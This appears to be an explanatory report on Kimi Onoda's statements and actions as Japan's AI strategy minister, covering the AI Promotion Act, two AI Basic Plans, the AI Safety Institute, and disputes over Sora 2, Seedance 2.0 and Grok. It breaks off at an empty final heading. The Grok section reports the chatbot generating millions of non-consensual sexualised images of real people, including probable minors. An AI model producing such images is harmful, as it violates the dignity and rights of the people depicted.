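# Kimi Onoda's statements on AI as Japan's minister for AI strategy

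## Who is Kimi Onoda, and what power over AI did she have?

Kimi Onoda is a Japanese politician of the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) who served as minister of state for artificial intelligence strategy from 21 October 2025 to 17 September 2026. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi then gave the post to Toshiharu Furukawa in a cabinet reshuffle and kept Onoda as economic security minister. During Onoda's eleven months in the post, the cabinet adopted two national AI plans. The government also made requests of the social network X and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, over copied anime characters and sexualised deepfakes (AI-made images or recordings that falsely show a real person). Onoda was the public face of much of this work, but she had little legal power over AI companies, and her statements are easy to misread without knowing this.

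### Career

According to her official profile, *ONODA Kimi* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan), Onoda graduated in political science from Takushoku University in 2005 and worked from 2008 to 2010 for ASGARD, a company that develops CDs and games. In 2010 she joined a school of government and management run by the LDP's Tokyo branch. In 2011 she won a seat on the council of Kita, a Tokyo ward, and she was re-elected in 2015. She entered the upper house of the national parliament in July 2016 as a member for Okayama, in western Japan, and was re-elected in July 2022. She became parliamentary vice-minister of justice in September 2020 and of defence in August 2022, both junior government posts. In 2024 she became chair of the upper house's foreign affairs and defence committee at short notice, after the previous chair resigned over the LDP's political funding scandal, according to her newsletter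 to voters, *国政報告レポート* (小野田, 2024).

Nothing in that career concerns AI, except perhaps her two years in games. Party politics probably had more to do with her promotion. In the 2025 LDP leadership race, she led the younger and middle-ranking lawmakers who supported Takaichi, and Adnkronos' *Profiles of Ministers in Japan’s Takaichi Cabinet II* (2025) also reports that she has strong support among conservative voters. Takaichi won, and Onoda entered the cabinet for the first time at 42.

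### Seven subjects under one minister

Onoda entered Takaichi's first cabinet with eight titles, which the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *TAKAICHI Sanae* lists. Two were for economic security, meaning the protection of supply chains, key technologies and infrastructure from foreign pressure or leakage. The others were for AI strategy, intellectual property strategy, science and technology, space, policy on foreign nationals, and "Cool Japan", the government's programme to promote Japanese anime, games and other culture. Onoda kept all eight when Takaichi formed her second cabinet on 18 February 2026, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *List of Ministers*.

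Onoda was therefore responsible for both promoting AI and overseeing intellectual property, at a time when artists and publishers were complaining about AI. Her predecessor, Minoru Kiuchi, had held AI, intellectual property, science, space, Cool Japan and economic security together under the previous prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba. Takaichi gave Onoda the same portfolios and added foreign nationals. At the first meeting of the AI Strategic Headquarters, the body of all cabinet ministers that draws up the national AI plan, Kiuchi spoke first as intellectual property minister, on the proper protection and use of creative property, and then as AI minister, on keeping Japan competitive, according to the minutes, 人工知能戦略本部 (2025).

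The most likely reason Onoda held both the AI and intellectual property portfolios is administrative. Both jobs consist of coordinating other ministries from inside the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and its April 2026 chart of duties puts the AI headquarters and a separate intellectual property headquarters under the same minister. Onoda could steer copyright policy but did not administer the Copyright Act, which belongs to the education ministry's Agency for Cultural Affairs. The two subjects also overlap. Article 3 of the AI Promotion Act, Japan's 2025 law on the research, development and use of AI, lists copyright infringement among the harms that misuse of AI may cause, along with crime and leaks of personal information. An AI minister would therefore have dealt with copyright in any case, but combining the jobs meant there was no separate intellectual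 property minister who could argue with her.

### What the AI Promotion Act allows

The Act has 28 articles and came fully into force on 1 September 2025, seven weeks before Onoda took office. Japanese Law Translation's English version, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), places most of the duties on the government.

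Article 18 requires the government to make an AI Basic Plan. The Headquarters drafts the plan, and the prime minister takes it to the cabinet for a decision and then publishes it without delay. Any change goes through the same steps, so the second plan went to the Headquarters on 10 July 2026 and to the cabinet on 14 July.

Articles 19 to 24 set up the Headquarters. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the AI minister are deputy chairs, and every other minister is a member. The deputy chairs' only stated task is to assist the chair. The prime minister, not the AI minister, is the competent minister for the Headquarters. Under Article 25, the Headquarters may request documents, opinions and explanations from ministries, local governments and public bodies, and may ask anyone else for cooperation where it finds a particular need. A panel of outside specialists, which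 the Act does not provide for, advises on the plan. Its chair is Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo.

Article 13 of the Act requires the government to write guidelines, in line with international norms, so that people develop and use AI properly. The Headquarters adopted a set on 19 December 2025. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), a public body older than the Act, gives more technical advice. Kiuchi (2025), in *Japan's Latest Science and Technology Policies*, dated its founding to February 2024 and described two of its guides, one on what to examine in a safety evaluation and one on testing an AI system from an attacker's point of view.

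Article 16 matters most for the disputes with companies. Under it, the government collects information on how people develop and use AI in Japan and abroad, analyses cases in which someone's use of AI for a wrongful purpose or by an improper method has infringed citizens' rights and interests, and considers countermeasures. Based on this work, it gives guidance, advice and information to research institutes, businesses and others, or takes "other necessary measures". Guidance here means a request or advice that a company can ignore without penalty. Such work started before Onoda became minister. Kiuchi said in The Science News' *AI Strategic Headquarters launched with Minoru Kiuchi in charge* (2025) that the government had already begun preliminary investigations into sexual deepfakes and the use of AI in hiring.

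The government can compel very little under these provisions. Article 7 says that businesses which develop, provide or use AI "must cooperate" with government measures, which is firmer wording than the same article's call for them to "endeavor" to use AI actively. But the Act contains no fines, criminal penalties, powers to enter premises or seize documents, or procedure for ordering a product off the market. A government could try to stretch the loose phrase "other necessary measures", but the Act has no sanction to enforce them. Article 16 gives its powers to "the national government", not to the AI minister personally.

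One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026) also says that, in substance, only Article 7 of the law is addressed to companies, and that the law contains no penalties. It adds that companies would be wrong to conclude they need do nothing, because the guidelines fill the gaps in the law and in practice set the standard of conduct. That seems right, though such a standard most affects firms that care about their standing with the Japanese government. Existing laws also still apply. Someone who uses AI to commit a crime or infringe a copyright can face the usual consequences from police, prosecutors and courts, none of which answered to Onoda.

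Parliament also had some interest in more technical safety work. The upper house (参議院) attached a resolution to the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案に対する附帯決議*, asking the government to promote research on AI alignment, which means making AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes. Such resolutions have political weight but do not bind the government.

### The digital minister and the September 2026 reshuffle

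Onoda shared even the coordinating role with Hisashi Matsumoto, the digital minister. According to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Eyes Cabinet Portfolio Changes in Reshuffle* (2026), Matsumoto was responsible for AI inside government agencies, while Onoda was responsible for promoting research and development. Matsumoto's main AI project was Gennai, a generative AI service for civil servants. Takaichi told the Headquarters in December 2025 that more than 100,000 officials would be able to use it from May 2026, an instruction quoted in the Digital Agency's slides, *ガバメントAI（源内）の取組* (2026).

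By the summer a third minister, industry minister Ryosei Akazawa, also had a large share of the government's work on AI. According to the minutes of the Headquarters meeting of 10 July 2026 (人工知能戦略本部, 2026), Takaichi put Onoda at the centre of work on "vertical AI", systems for a particular field such as drug discovery or policing, and told her to arrange for Japan to host an international AI summit soon. Akazawa got "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. Matsumoto spoke about Gennai and about rules for AI agents in government.

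Influence over AI policy was also shifting towards the Digital Agency. On 7 July Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, announced a new council to carry out AI and digital reform across society, with its secretariat in that agency. In 首相官邸's *デジタル行財政改革会議* (2026), Kihara attributes the decision to an instruction Takaichi gave in June. So the merger of the two ministerial posts in September followed a reorganisation that had begun three months earlier.

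The reported reason for the merger fits that history. A week before the reshuffle, unnamed sources told Jiji Press that Takaichi wanted to streamline overlapping roles and clarify responsibilities, and that calls were growing within the government for a single minister to handle AI. None of this concerned Onoda's performance. *Japan PM projects stability with Cabinet reshuffle but remains ‘on thin ice’* (Sim, 2026) reported that Takaichi kept eight core ministers, including Onoda, and explained that their posts depended on personal rapport with foreign counterparts or drove flagship policies. The loss of the AI title is therefore hard to present as a punishment.

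Furukawa is a former surgeon and lawyer who represents Saitama in the upper house, according to 日本時事新聞's *古川俊治デジタル相はどんな人か* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *List of Ministers, State Ministers and Parliamentary Vice-Ministers* now gives Furukawa's brief as digital transformation, AI strategy, intellectual property, science and technology, space, ocean policy and cybersecurity. Onoda kept economic security and policy on foreign nationals and gained infectious disease crisis management. AI and intellectual property moved together, so one minister is still responsible for both. Akazawa now also has a title for bringing AI into use across society, so the merger did not put all of AI under one minister.

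On 22 October 2026, Kihara instructed Furukawa, Onoda's successor, to review the AI Promotion Act and related laws and to strengthen AISI further, according to 首相官邸's *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026). Throughout Onoda's term, the Act remained in its original form, which had no penalties.

### How far the records show her own view

The evidence of what Onoda thought about AI ranges from her live answers to reporters to plans the whole cabinet adopted, and some of it is more reliable than the rest.

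Her answers at press conferences come closest to her own voice, since reporters choose the questions and can press her on a reply. But she still spoke as a minister. At the new cabinet's first meeting, on the night of 21 October 2025, Kihara reminded ministers that anything they said in press conferences, interviews, lectures or social media posts would always count as coming from a member of the Takaichi cabinet, and told them to keep to policies the government had already decided. The published minutes, 首相官邸's *初閣議及び閣僚懇談会議事録* (2025), include this instruction.

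Prepared statements need more caution than live answers. In the November 2025 issue of her newsletter, 小野田's *国政報告レポート* (2025), Onoda wrote that Japan had to launch a "counter-offensive" (反転攻勢) because the global race to develop AI was intensifying, and promised the necessary support measures and institutional responses. Ishiba had used the same word at the Headquarters two months earlier, for the same reason, and had called for the same measures and responses. Onoda may well have agreed with every word, but the combative wording was standing government language that stayed in use after the prime minister changed.

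The expert panel's minutes record what Onoda said to its members, but the Headquarters' minutes sometimes include almost none of her words. When she presented the second AI Basic Plan to the Headquarters on 10 July 2026, the minutes gave a paragraph each to the agriculture, environment and other ministers, but noted only that Onoda explained the agenda. Where minutes do quote a minister, officials have often prepared the text, so it is better evidence of what Onoda was willing to say on the record than of what she would have chosen to say.

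Documents adopted by the whole cabinet, above all the two AI Basic Plans, are the strongest evidence of government policy but the weakest evidence of Onoda's personal opinion. She oversaw the work on them and had to defend them, but eighteen other cabinet members, including the prime minister, also approved them, and ministries with their own interests supplied much of the content. A sentence in a plan can be treated as her view only if she also argued for it in her own words.

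## What did she say Japan's AI plans should achieve, and how did she speak of safety?

Onoda told the expert panel that Japan's AI plans should bring investment into AI and persuade a nervous public to use it. She spoke of safety mostly as a means to those ends, arguing that people who trust AI will use it and that their use will help Japanese companies build better AI. The cabinet made the same argument in both AI Basic Plans. In the minutes of her remarks, she mentions psychological harm, jobs and copyright, but not humans losing control of AI.

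### Her remarks before the first plan

In the statement from her first press conference, printed in her newsletter, Onoda put economic security first and repeated Ishiba's call for a "counter-offensive" in the passage on AI. She gave a fuller account on 4 November 2025, when she opened the expert panel's second meeting. Her words here are translated from the minutes, which are officials' summaries in Japanese.

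Onoda began by describing a recent courtesy call on Takaichi by Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. Onoda had attended with Akiko Murakami, the head of AISI, and she welcomed an agreement between Anthropic and AISI to cooperate. She said Japan needed stronger safety and security so that trustworthy AI could set off a virtuous circle of innovation, and she wanted faster work on strengthening AISI. She described investment in trustworthy AI as "crisis management investment", Takaichi's label for spending that protects the country against major risks while helping the economy grow. She said the AI Basic Plan and its accompanying guidelines were the key to "dispelling public anxiety about using AI and promoting its use" (translated).

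Her closing remarks that evening responded to points members had just made. One member had proposed using the National Diet Library as a source of reliable Japanese data, and Onoda wondered how anyone would get paper records into a form AI could learn from. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony had warned that young people who talk to AI every day may suffer if it suddenly refuses to answer. Yuko Harayama, who heads a Tokyo support centre for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, wanted the plan to cover dependence and emotional manipulation. Onoda listed psychological risk among the important issues the guidelines should sort out. She also said copyright was a problem companies could not handle alone. Finally, she went well beyond the standard government language of her opening speech, saying she felt strongly that the government would have to review its policies as a whole because of AI's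 effects on industry and jobs.

Two members disliked the word "counter-offensive". Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo thought foreigners could misunderstand it, and Harayama thought it made Japan look like a country trying to catch up. The cabinet kept the Japanese word in the first plan, but officials translated it as "strategic offensive". In the English version of the second plan, it seems to have become a "recovery push".

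On 20 November Onoda told the government's science advisers, who were discussing the panel's progress, that science and innovation were "the source of national strength" (translated), according to the minutes. On 5 December she thanked the public for its comments on the outlines of the plan and the guidelines. The government had received 603 comments on the plan in a week, mainly about how to combine innovation with risk control, and 352 on the guidelines, mainly about false information and intellectual property. According to the December minutes, she also said that the two documents were "only a starting point" (translated) and that work on industry and on training people for AI still lay ahead.

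### The first plan and its missing targets

The Headquarters approved the plan on 19 December in a ten-minute meeting. Onoda presented it, but the Headquarters' minutes do not record what she said. Four days later the cabinet adopted it along with dozens of other items. The cabinet minutes show that two other ministers spoke about their own strategies that day, but they record no remarks by Onoda, who was present.

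In the Cabinet Office's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE BASIC PLAN* (2025, provisional English translation), ministers admitted that people in Japan did not yet actively use AI in daily life and work. They said AI investment and development had fallen behind even some smaller economies, and the gap was growing every year. They saw low use as a cause of slow development, since AI research and practical use are closely linked.

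Their answer was "trustworthy AI". They argued that Japan had invested too little and too late in large general models, but that markets had begun to value applications for particular industries. Japan could compete there, they said, because it had a broad industrial base and good data from industry, healthcare and research. The plan connects trustworthiness with transparency, fairness and safety, and also with Japan's existing reputation for reliability. It sets no test for whether an AI system is trustworthy, so the phrase is partly a safety aim and partly a brand of the kind Ema had asked for in November.

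Four lines of policy follow:

- "Adopt AI" means using it widely, starting with the government itself, and sharing data between organisations.
- "Create AI" covers Japanese models, computing power, robots and AI for scientific research.
- "Enhance AI trustworthiness" covers guidelines, AISI and international rules.
- "Collaborate with AI" deals with jobs, education and the abilities that people will still need.

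Onoda inherited these four lines from Ishiba, who had set them out in almost the same words at the Headquarters' first meeting on 12 September 2025, according to the minutes.

The final text has no percentage target for public use of AI and no sum for private investment. The closest the Japanese text comes to a target for use is the aim that almost everyone, whatever their generation, should be willing to "try it first" (translated). On 19 December, Takaichi promised more than 1 trillion yen for AI measures for the time being, but that was government spending. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025) reported that the government hoped to set an investment target the following summer.

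The panel had argued about numerical targets all autumn. Masaya Mori of the advertising group Hakuhodo DY wanted firm goals, such as making 90% of working documents readable by AI within two years. Ema feared that a simple usage target would lead organisations to adopt AI for show. In November Onoda told the panel that she was deeply persuaded by members' comments on performance indicators, though the members disagreed. In December the lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka said that figures without a basis would damage the policy's credibility and that the government did not need to force them in yet. Leaving the targets out was defensible because the panel had started discussing the plan only in September, but it also made any failure of the plan harder to show.

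### What changed in the second plan

The panel was already discussing a revision when Onoda spoke to it on 9 April 2026. She explained the revision by saying the government had to respond to AI's rapid technical progress. According to the minutes, she listed developments since December, including trials of Gennai and work on investment in vertical and physical AI. She emphasized most the training of people who understand both AI and the workplace where it will be used. She also wanted help for small companies, farming, forestry and fisheries.

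The cabinet adopted the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE BASIC PLAN* (2026) on 14 July. It centres on AI agents, which plan a task, carry it out, check the result and correct their own work. The first plan had also mentioned agents and robots, but ministers now expected agents to run whole operations in companies and government. Vertical AI would gather skilled workers' experience as data, including their unwritten knowledge, and physical AI would act on that data through machines. Ministers also called for "AI sovereignty", meaning that Japan should not rely too heavily on any one country or company for its AI.

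The case for these plans rests on Japan's shortage of workers. Cabinet Office slides from July 2026 put the fall in the working-age population outside Tokyo at about 15 million over 30 years. They also cite an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could cut working hours by 17.2% on average, equal to the work of about 12 million people. The estimate gives a sense of scale, but it cannot show that machines will fill the particular jobs for which Japan lacks workers, since time saved in a Tokyo office does little to help a care home in a shrinking town.

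Ministers reported one clear success in government, where about 180,000 employees were using AI through Gennai, well above the 100,000 Takaichi had asked for. But they conceded that Japan's gap with other growing countries in AI use and private investment had widened by 2025. Most of that widening happened before the first plan existed, so it is weak evidence of whether the plan worked.

On public use, the second plan aims for almost all citizens to use AI routinely, again without a percentage or a date. Takaichi had told Onoda in December to add investment targets by the summer. Instead, a footnote appeared with projections of combined public and private investment up to fiscal 2040. The English wording is confusing, but the figures seem to be 23.1 trillion yen for vertical AI, 10.5 trillion for physical AI and 68 trillion for semiconductors. These forecasts came from a June meeting of the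 government's economic councils and don't require any company to invest. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan’s Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) promises to monitor progress with "appropriate benchmarks and KPIs" but gives no values for them.

### The AI Safety Institute

Onoda's most consistent request on safety was to strengthen AISI. She raised it in November, and in April she listed adding functions and staff to the institute among the government's current work. Akiko Murakami, the institute's head, told the panel in November that AISI had a weaker staff than its British counterpart. In December she asked the government to aim to double AISI's staff and budget, but warned that the institute would have to adapt to such fast growth.

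In the first plan, the cabinet promised to "immediately" about double the staff of Japan's AISI. Its benchmark was the UK's AI Security Institute, with about 200 people and an initial budget of £100 million, or roughly 20 billion yen. At the Headquarters, Prime Minister Takaichi went further and told Onoda and Akazawa to bring in people from every ministry, industry and universities, with the aim of a 200-strong institute like Britain's. Doubling the staff would meet that goal only if AISI already had about 100 people.

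The second plan has no staff number at all. The cabinet promised to hire more technical experts and gave AISI a longer list of work:

- writing safety and security guidance, including for AI agents
- testing the most capable models for threats to national security
- collecting and sharing information from abroad on weaknesses in AI systems and on incidents
- helping to write international rules and standards

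The cabinet also wanted a way for AISI's test results to change ministries' rules and operations. That could matter more than the size of AISI's staff, since finding a dangerous ability achieves little if no ministry has to respond. But the cabinet did not say which results would require action, or what kind of action.

Some panel members wanted AISI to work on more than safety. Murakami herself said in November that its real purpose was to strengthen Japan by speeding up innovation, and that it should work with organisations that promote AI. Ren Ito of the AI company Sakana AI also favoured a broad role, but warned against making the institute responsible for everything. Under Murakami's approach, the institute may find it harder to report that a product is unsafe, because it would also be promoting AI. The minutes do not record Onoda's view on this.

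### Loss of control and cyberattacks

Before Onoda took office, Seiichiro Murakami, internal affairs minister under Ishiba (not the Murakami who heads AISI), had raised a more extreme danger. He said at the Headquarters on 12 September 2025 that AI was advancing at "ultra-high speed" (translated), and that people had pointed to its military use by other countries and to the problem of humans becoming unable to control it. He wanted Japan to study other countries' strategies closely and gather real experts before it wrote its plan.

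Murakami was passing on others' concern about loss of control and did not say how likely he thought it was. None of his colleagues took it up in the statements recorded that day. Kiuchi, then AI minister, spoke of keeping AI centred on humans, and Ishiba spoke of people who use AI to violate others' rights. When the Headquarters approved the plan in December, loss of control was no longer part of the discussion. The new internal affairs minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, talked about dependence on foreign AI, false information and security.

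It is also missing from the plan's list of risks. The cabinet named technical failures such as false answers, and social harms including discrimination, crime, excessive dependence, violations of privacy and copyright, environmental damage and false information. It listed cyberattacks under national security. The Japanese text also lists anxiety about jobs and the economy, which the English translation leaves out.

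The minutes of Onoda's remarks on 4 November, 5 December and 9 April contain nothing about loss of human control, the most capable models or AI-driven cyberattacks. She may have spoken about these subjects elsewhere, since she also attended other meetings, including the panel's session on 26 June, and answered reporters' questions.

The April meeting is the most telling case, because members raised safety with her directly. Kunihiro Tanaka, who runs the cloud company Sakura Internet, said that AI could find unknown flaws in newly released device software and attack them within tens of minutes, too fast for human defenders. Harayama warned that humans could end up "out of the loop", using systems too complex for them to step in. Yosuke Okada, head of the AI company ABEJA, suggested that the law might one day have to require AI, instead of people, to keep other AI safe. In her closing remarks,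 Onoda thanked members for their ideas on investment, training, data and AISI, but did not address any of these warnings. She had mentioned members' worries about psychological harm in November, so her silence in April may reflect what she thought most urgent. It may also reflect a short closing speech and an incomplete summary.

By July the cabinet was treating cyberattacks by AI as a serious threat. In the second plan, ministers warned that AI agents could find weaknesses in a system and plan, carry out and adjust an attack on their own. They promised to use the most capable models to search for flaws in critical government systems. Under a security package called Project YATA-Shield, the government would also warn operators of essential infrastructure, starting with sectors such as finance. Onoda oversaw the plan, but the Cabinet Secretariat, not her office, leads this work.

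Loss of control still did not appear as a separate risk. The nearest items are large failures caused by chains of malfunctions, and confusion over who is responsible when an agent acts. Ministers wanted people to keep responsibility for decisions, and a footnote describes arrangements ranging from direct human involvement in each task to humans only designing and monitoring the process. These ideas depend on people being able to intervene when they decide to, and Seiichiro Murakami was concerned that they might lose that ability.

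### Do promotion and risk control support each other?

Onoda argued that safety matters because it makes people willing to use AI. Some of the panel's evidence supports her. Shinichi Yamaguchi, who studies the social effects of information technology, told the April meeting that companies used to hold back from AI because they lacked skilled people and knowledge, but now did so because of vague fears about data leaks and the law. Clear rules could help these companies and would also make AI safer to use.

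Okada of ABEJA disagreed in part. In December he said a country trying to be the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI would inevitably face a trade-off between innovation and risk control, though he thought the plan balanced them very well. Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC had warned in November that too much regulation could hold back innovation, and she preferred technical fixes where they would work. Kitano thought the public comments showed a strong dislike of risk. He wanted the government to answer those worries carefully but put more emphasis on growth and economic security.

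Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, asked for numerical targets for safety as well as for use, and for regular checks on whether companies follow the guidelines. In April he added that the government relies on companies' voluntary cooperation to gather information under Article 16, and that this may not be enough once AI becomes part of society's basic infrastructure. AISI's Murakami also said in December that the guidelines would remain empty talk without concrete measures.

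Officials mostly answered that binding rules could wait. Tetsuro Fukunaga, a senior Cabinet Office official, said in November that the government would consider changes to the draft but that some large questions needed longer discussion after the end of the year. In December the intellectual property secretariat defended starting with guidelines and winning public understanding. The second plan was somewhat closer to Ikegai's position. In it, the cabinet promised to use Article 16 more quickly and to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act, but did not commit to penalties or to a duty to hand over information.

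Onoda's argument works best for risks that deter users, such as leaks and false answers, because a company that fixes those problems gains customers. It works less well when the harm falls on someone else, as when a firm replaces its staff or a criminal uses a capable model to attack a hospital. Better guidelines may make the firm more confident about using AI without helping the people who lose their jobs. Public anxiety is also a poor measure of danger, because a good information campaign can reduce it without changing the systems.

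AI agents make the conflict harder to avoid. They save labour because they need less human attention, but that also makes it easier for a mistake to spread before anyone notices. In a July plan, ministers acknowledged that agents had made the risks considerably more serious and told every part of government to prepare to use agents.

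## What did she do about sexualised deepfakes and copied anime characters?

Between October 2025 and February 2026, users of OpenAI's Sora 2 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 made videos of characters owned by Japanese companies, and users of Grok, the chatbot built into X, altered photographs of real people to make them appear undressed. Onoda publicly criticised X and ByteDance and said the government would consider legal measures over Grok. Her predecessor made the government's request to OpenAI. The government does not appear to have gone beyond making requests in any of the three cases.

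### What Japanese copyright law allows

The disputes over Sora 2 and Seedance depend on a distinction between training a model and using what it produces.

Under Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, anyone, whether a company or a university, may copy protected works for data analysis, including AI training, without asking or paying the owner. The idea is that analysing drawings for patterns is different from enjoying them as an audience would. The exception does not apply if the copying is also meant to let people enjoy what the works express, or if it would unreasonably harm the owner's interests.

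A court would judge AI output by the same tests as other material, asking whether a video resembles the protected expression in an earlier work and whether its maker relied on that work. Copyright does not cover style alone, so a video that merely looks like anime is usually lawful, but posting a recognisable Mario online without permission can infringe. In *第 1 回構想委員会コメント*, Shunsuke Muramatsu of Sony Music told a government committee that many Sora 2 images and videos seemed very likely to rely on and resemble famous works.

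### Sora 2

OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. Sora 2 generated short videos with speech and sound effects from text descriptions, and it came with a social app for sharing the videos. Many people used it to make clips of characters from Pokémon, Dragon Ball, One Piece and Demon Slayer, according to heise online's *Japan admonishes OpenAI for copyright infringement in AI-generated anime videos*.

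The Cabinet Office asked OpenAI on 6 October to prevent copyright infringement. Minoru Kiuchi, then the minister for intellectual property, announced the request on 10 October, as Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025) reported. Onoda took office on 21 October, after the request was made, but readers could easily credit her with it because later reports mention it next to her name. For example, a Kyodo News story on Grok, republished as Bernama's *JAPAN CALLS ON X TO TAKE MEASURES AGAINST AI-GENERATED SEXUALISED IMAGES* (2026), quotes Onoda and then adds that "the government" had asked for improvements to Sora the year before.

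Kiuchi called anime and manga "irreplaceable treasures". Under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, officials could at least ask OpenAI how its filters and deletion procedures worked, so heise online was only partly right to object that Japan had no legal basis for its demand.

Masaaki Taira, then digital minister, asked for more, according to The Japan Times. He wanted OpenAI to move from an opt-out system, in which people can use a character until its owner objects, to an opt-in system, in which the owner has to agree first. He also wanted it to pay owners and delete videos at their request. Taira said OpenAI had complied with the deletion request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised rights holders more control over their characters a few days after the launch.

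This did not satisfy the Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), an anti-piracy group set up in 2002 at the urging of two Japanese ministries. On 27 October CODA demanded that OpenAI stop training Sora 2 on CODA members' works without permission and respond sincerely to members' complaints about infringing videos. It published both demands in *OpenAI 社に「Sora 2」の運用に関する要望書を提出* (2025).

CODA argued that Sora 2 produced such close copies because OpenAI had trained it on Japanese works. It said the copying during training may itself infringe copyright in such a case. It added that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance and a company cannot escape liability by waiting for owners to object.

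The point about permission is strong for the videos. For training, it leaves out Article 30-4, under which a developer often needs no permission. CODA's claim about training is best understood as an argument that this exception does not apply. If OpenAI trained the model partly so that people could watch recognisable characters, the copying was meant for enjoyment, which the exception does not cover. Frequent close copies are some evidence of that purpose but not proof, since a model can memorise popular characters without its developer intending it to. A Japanese court might also have to decide whether Japanese law covers training done abroad.

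CODA addressed its letter to OpenAI, so Onoda had no duty to answer it. In the expert panel's minutes, she came closest to responding on 4 November, eight days later. Yohei Sadoshima, who runs the creative agency Cork, told the panel that Japanese publishers and studios were doing little more than raising the problem, while many US AI companies were shaping the rules through court cases. He thought private companies would be too slow to close that gap, and that the state had to decide how to deal with American and Chinese AI content. Onoda agreed in her closing remarks that the government should consider how to respond to developments abroad. The minutes of that meeting do not record her mentioning Sora 2 or CODA, or saying whether AI training should require permission.

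On 27 March 2026, OpenAI told CODA that it would close Sora 2 entirely, including the service that let other companies build on it. CODA wrote in *OpenAI 社から「Sora2」サービス終了に関する報告を受領* (2026) that it had kept talking to OpenAI since the letter. It called the closure a milestone in its efforts, but did not say its complaints had caused it. It also warned that other companies had already begun offering similar services.

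### Grok

Many X users gave Grok photographs of real women and children and asked it to undress them or put them in bikinis. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* puts the number of sexualised images Grok generated between 29 December 2025 and 9 January 2026 at about 3 million, including 23,000 that probably showed minors. These figures are not specific to Japan and come from an AI-written summary, so they are best treated as rough.

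At a press conference on 16 January, Onoda said the Cabinet Office had asked X for immediate improvements to Grok and had received no response, according to Kaneko's Reuters report, *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images*. If the situation did not improve, she said, the government would "promptly examine all possible options, including legal measures". Officials had also asked X to report how it planned to deal with the problem, and might issue guidance under the AI Promotion Act if they saw no improvement, according to Bernama. Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026) reported that they also sent X written questions about how it prevented AI images from violating people's privacy and their rights over their own likeness.

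Kwaak (2026), in *Japan rebukes X over Grok sexual deepfake images, promises action*, called this Japan's sternest warning yet. It was still weaker than it sounded, because X had apparently ignored one request and guidance would only have been another. It is unclear from the Reuters and Kyodo reports whether Onoda's "legal measures" meant that guidance, new legislation, or action by other authorities under existing law. Fake images can violate a person's rights to their reputation and to the commercial use of their likeness, but victims mostly have to enforce those rights themselves.

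Her public warning also came too late to have prompted X's best-known changes. Late on 14 January, xAI, the Elon Musk company that develops Grok, said it had stopped users from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and was blocking users from generating such images where they are illegal. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) described these measures as a response to a global backlash. The Cabinet Office may have contacted X before then, but other governments were doing much more. Malaysia and Indonesia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain and Canada were running their own investigations.

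By 17 January X had told Ireland's AI minister that Grok could no longer remove or reduce people's clothing anywhere in the world, according to Bernama's *IRISH AI MINISTER VOICES CONCERNS ABOUT X’S GROK TOOL* (2026). If that was true, people in Japan also benefited. But the Japanese government does not appear to have published a reply from X or issued guidance under the Act. *EU launches inquiry into X over sexually explicit images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that the European Commission still opened an inquiry on 26 January, after X announced its changes. French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February.

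### Seedance 2.0

ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0 on 12 February 2026. Users could upload images and clips, including pictures of characters, as well as write prompts. In one of the videos that spread online, the science-fiction hero Ultraman fought Prime Minister Takaichi.

Onoda told reporters the next day that "a situation in which existing copyrighted materials are used without permission cannot be overlooked," according to Jiji Press' *Japan Minister Onoda Raps ByteDance’s New AI Video Model* (2026). Jiji added that the government planned to find out what was happening and seek improvements while working with the company. But Kwaak (2026), in *ByteDance faces Japan scrutiny over AI clips using copyrighted characters*, wrote that the government had already "directed" ByteDance to act. Officials may well have contacted the company before Onoda spoke, but they had no power to direct it.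 Jiji's report mentions no legal basis.

Onoda was probably talking about the videos, where Japanese law supports her much more than it does on training. If she meant training, her statement went further than the law, which often allows companies to train on protected works without permission. She did not say whether ByteDance or the person who uploaded a picture of Ultraman should take the blame.

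American studios acted just as quickly and made more precise demands. Disney sent ByteDance a legal letter on the day Onoda spoke, according to an Axios story that Currier (2026) quotes. Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures followed within days. ByteDance answered that it respected intellectual property and was adding safeguards. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the big Hollywood studios, then wrote that it needed "far more than general statements" and gave ByteDance until 27 February to list the specific steps it had taken, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0*.

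The dispute lasted until August, when ByteDance signed a memorandum of understanding with the MPA, according to Jackson Chen's *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs* (2026). Charlene Chen's *ByteDance and Hollywood reach copyright pact for AI video and image tools* (2026) reports that the agreement covered ByteDance's image and video models. TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) connects Seedance's new safeguards to the dispute. ByteDance does not appear to have responded publicly to the Japanese government. Japanese rights holders benefit from the agreement only if ByteDance gives similar protection to characters that MPA members don't own.

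### A code for AI companies

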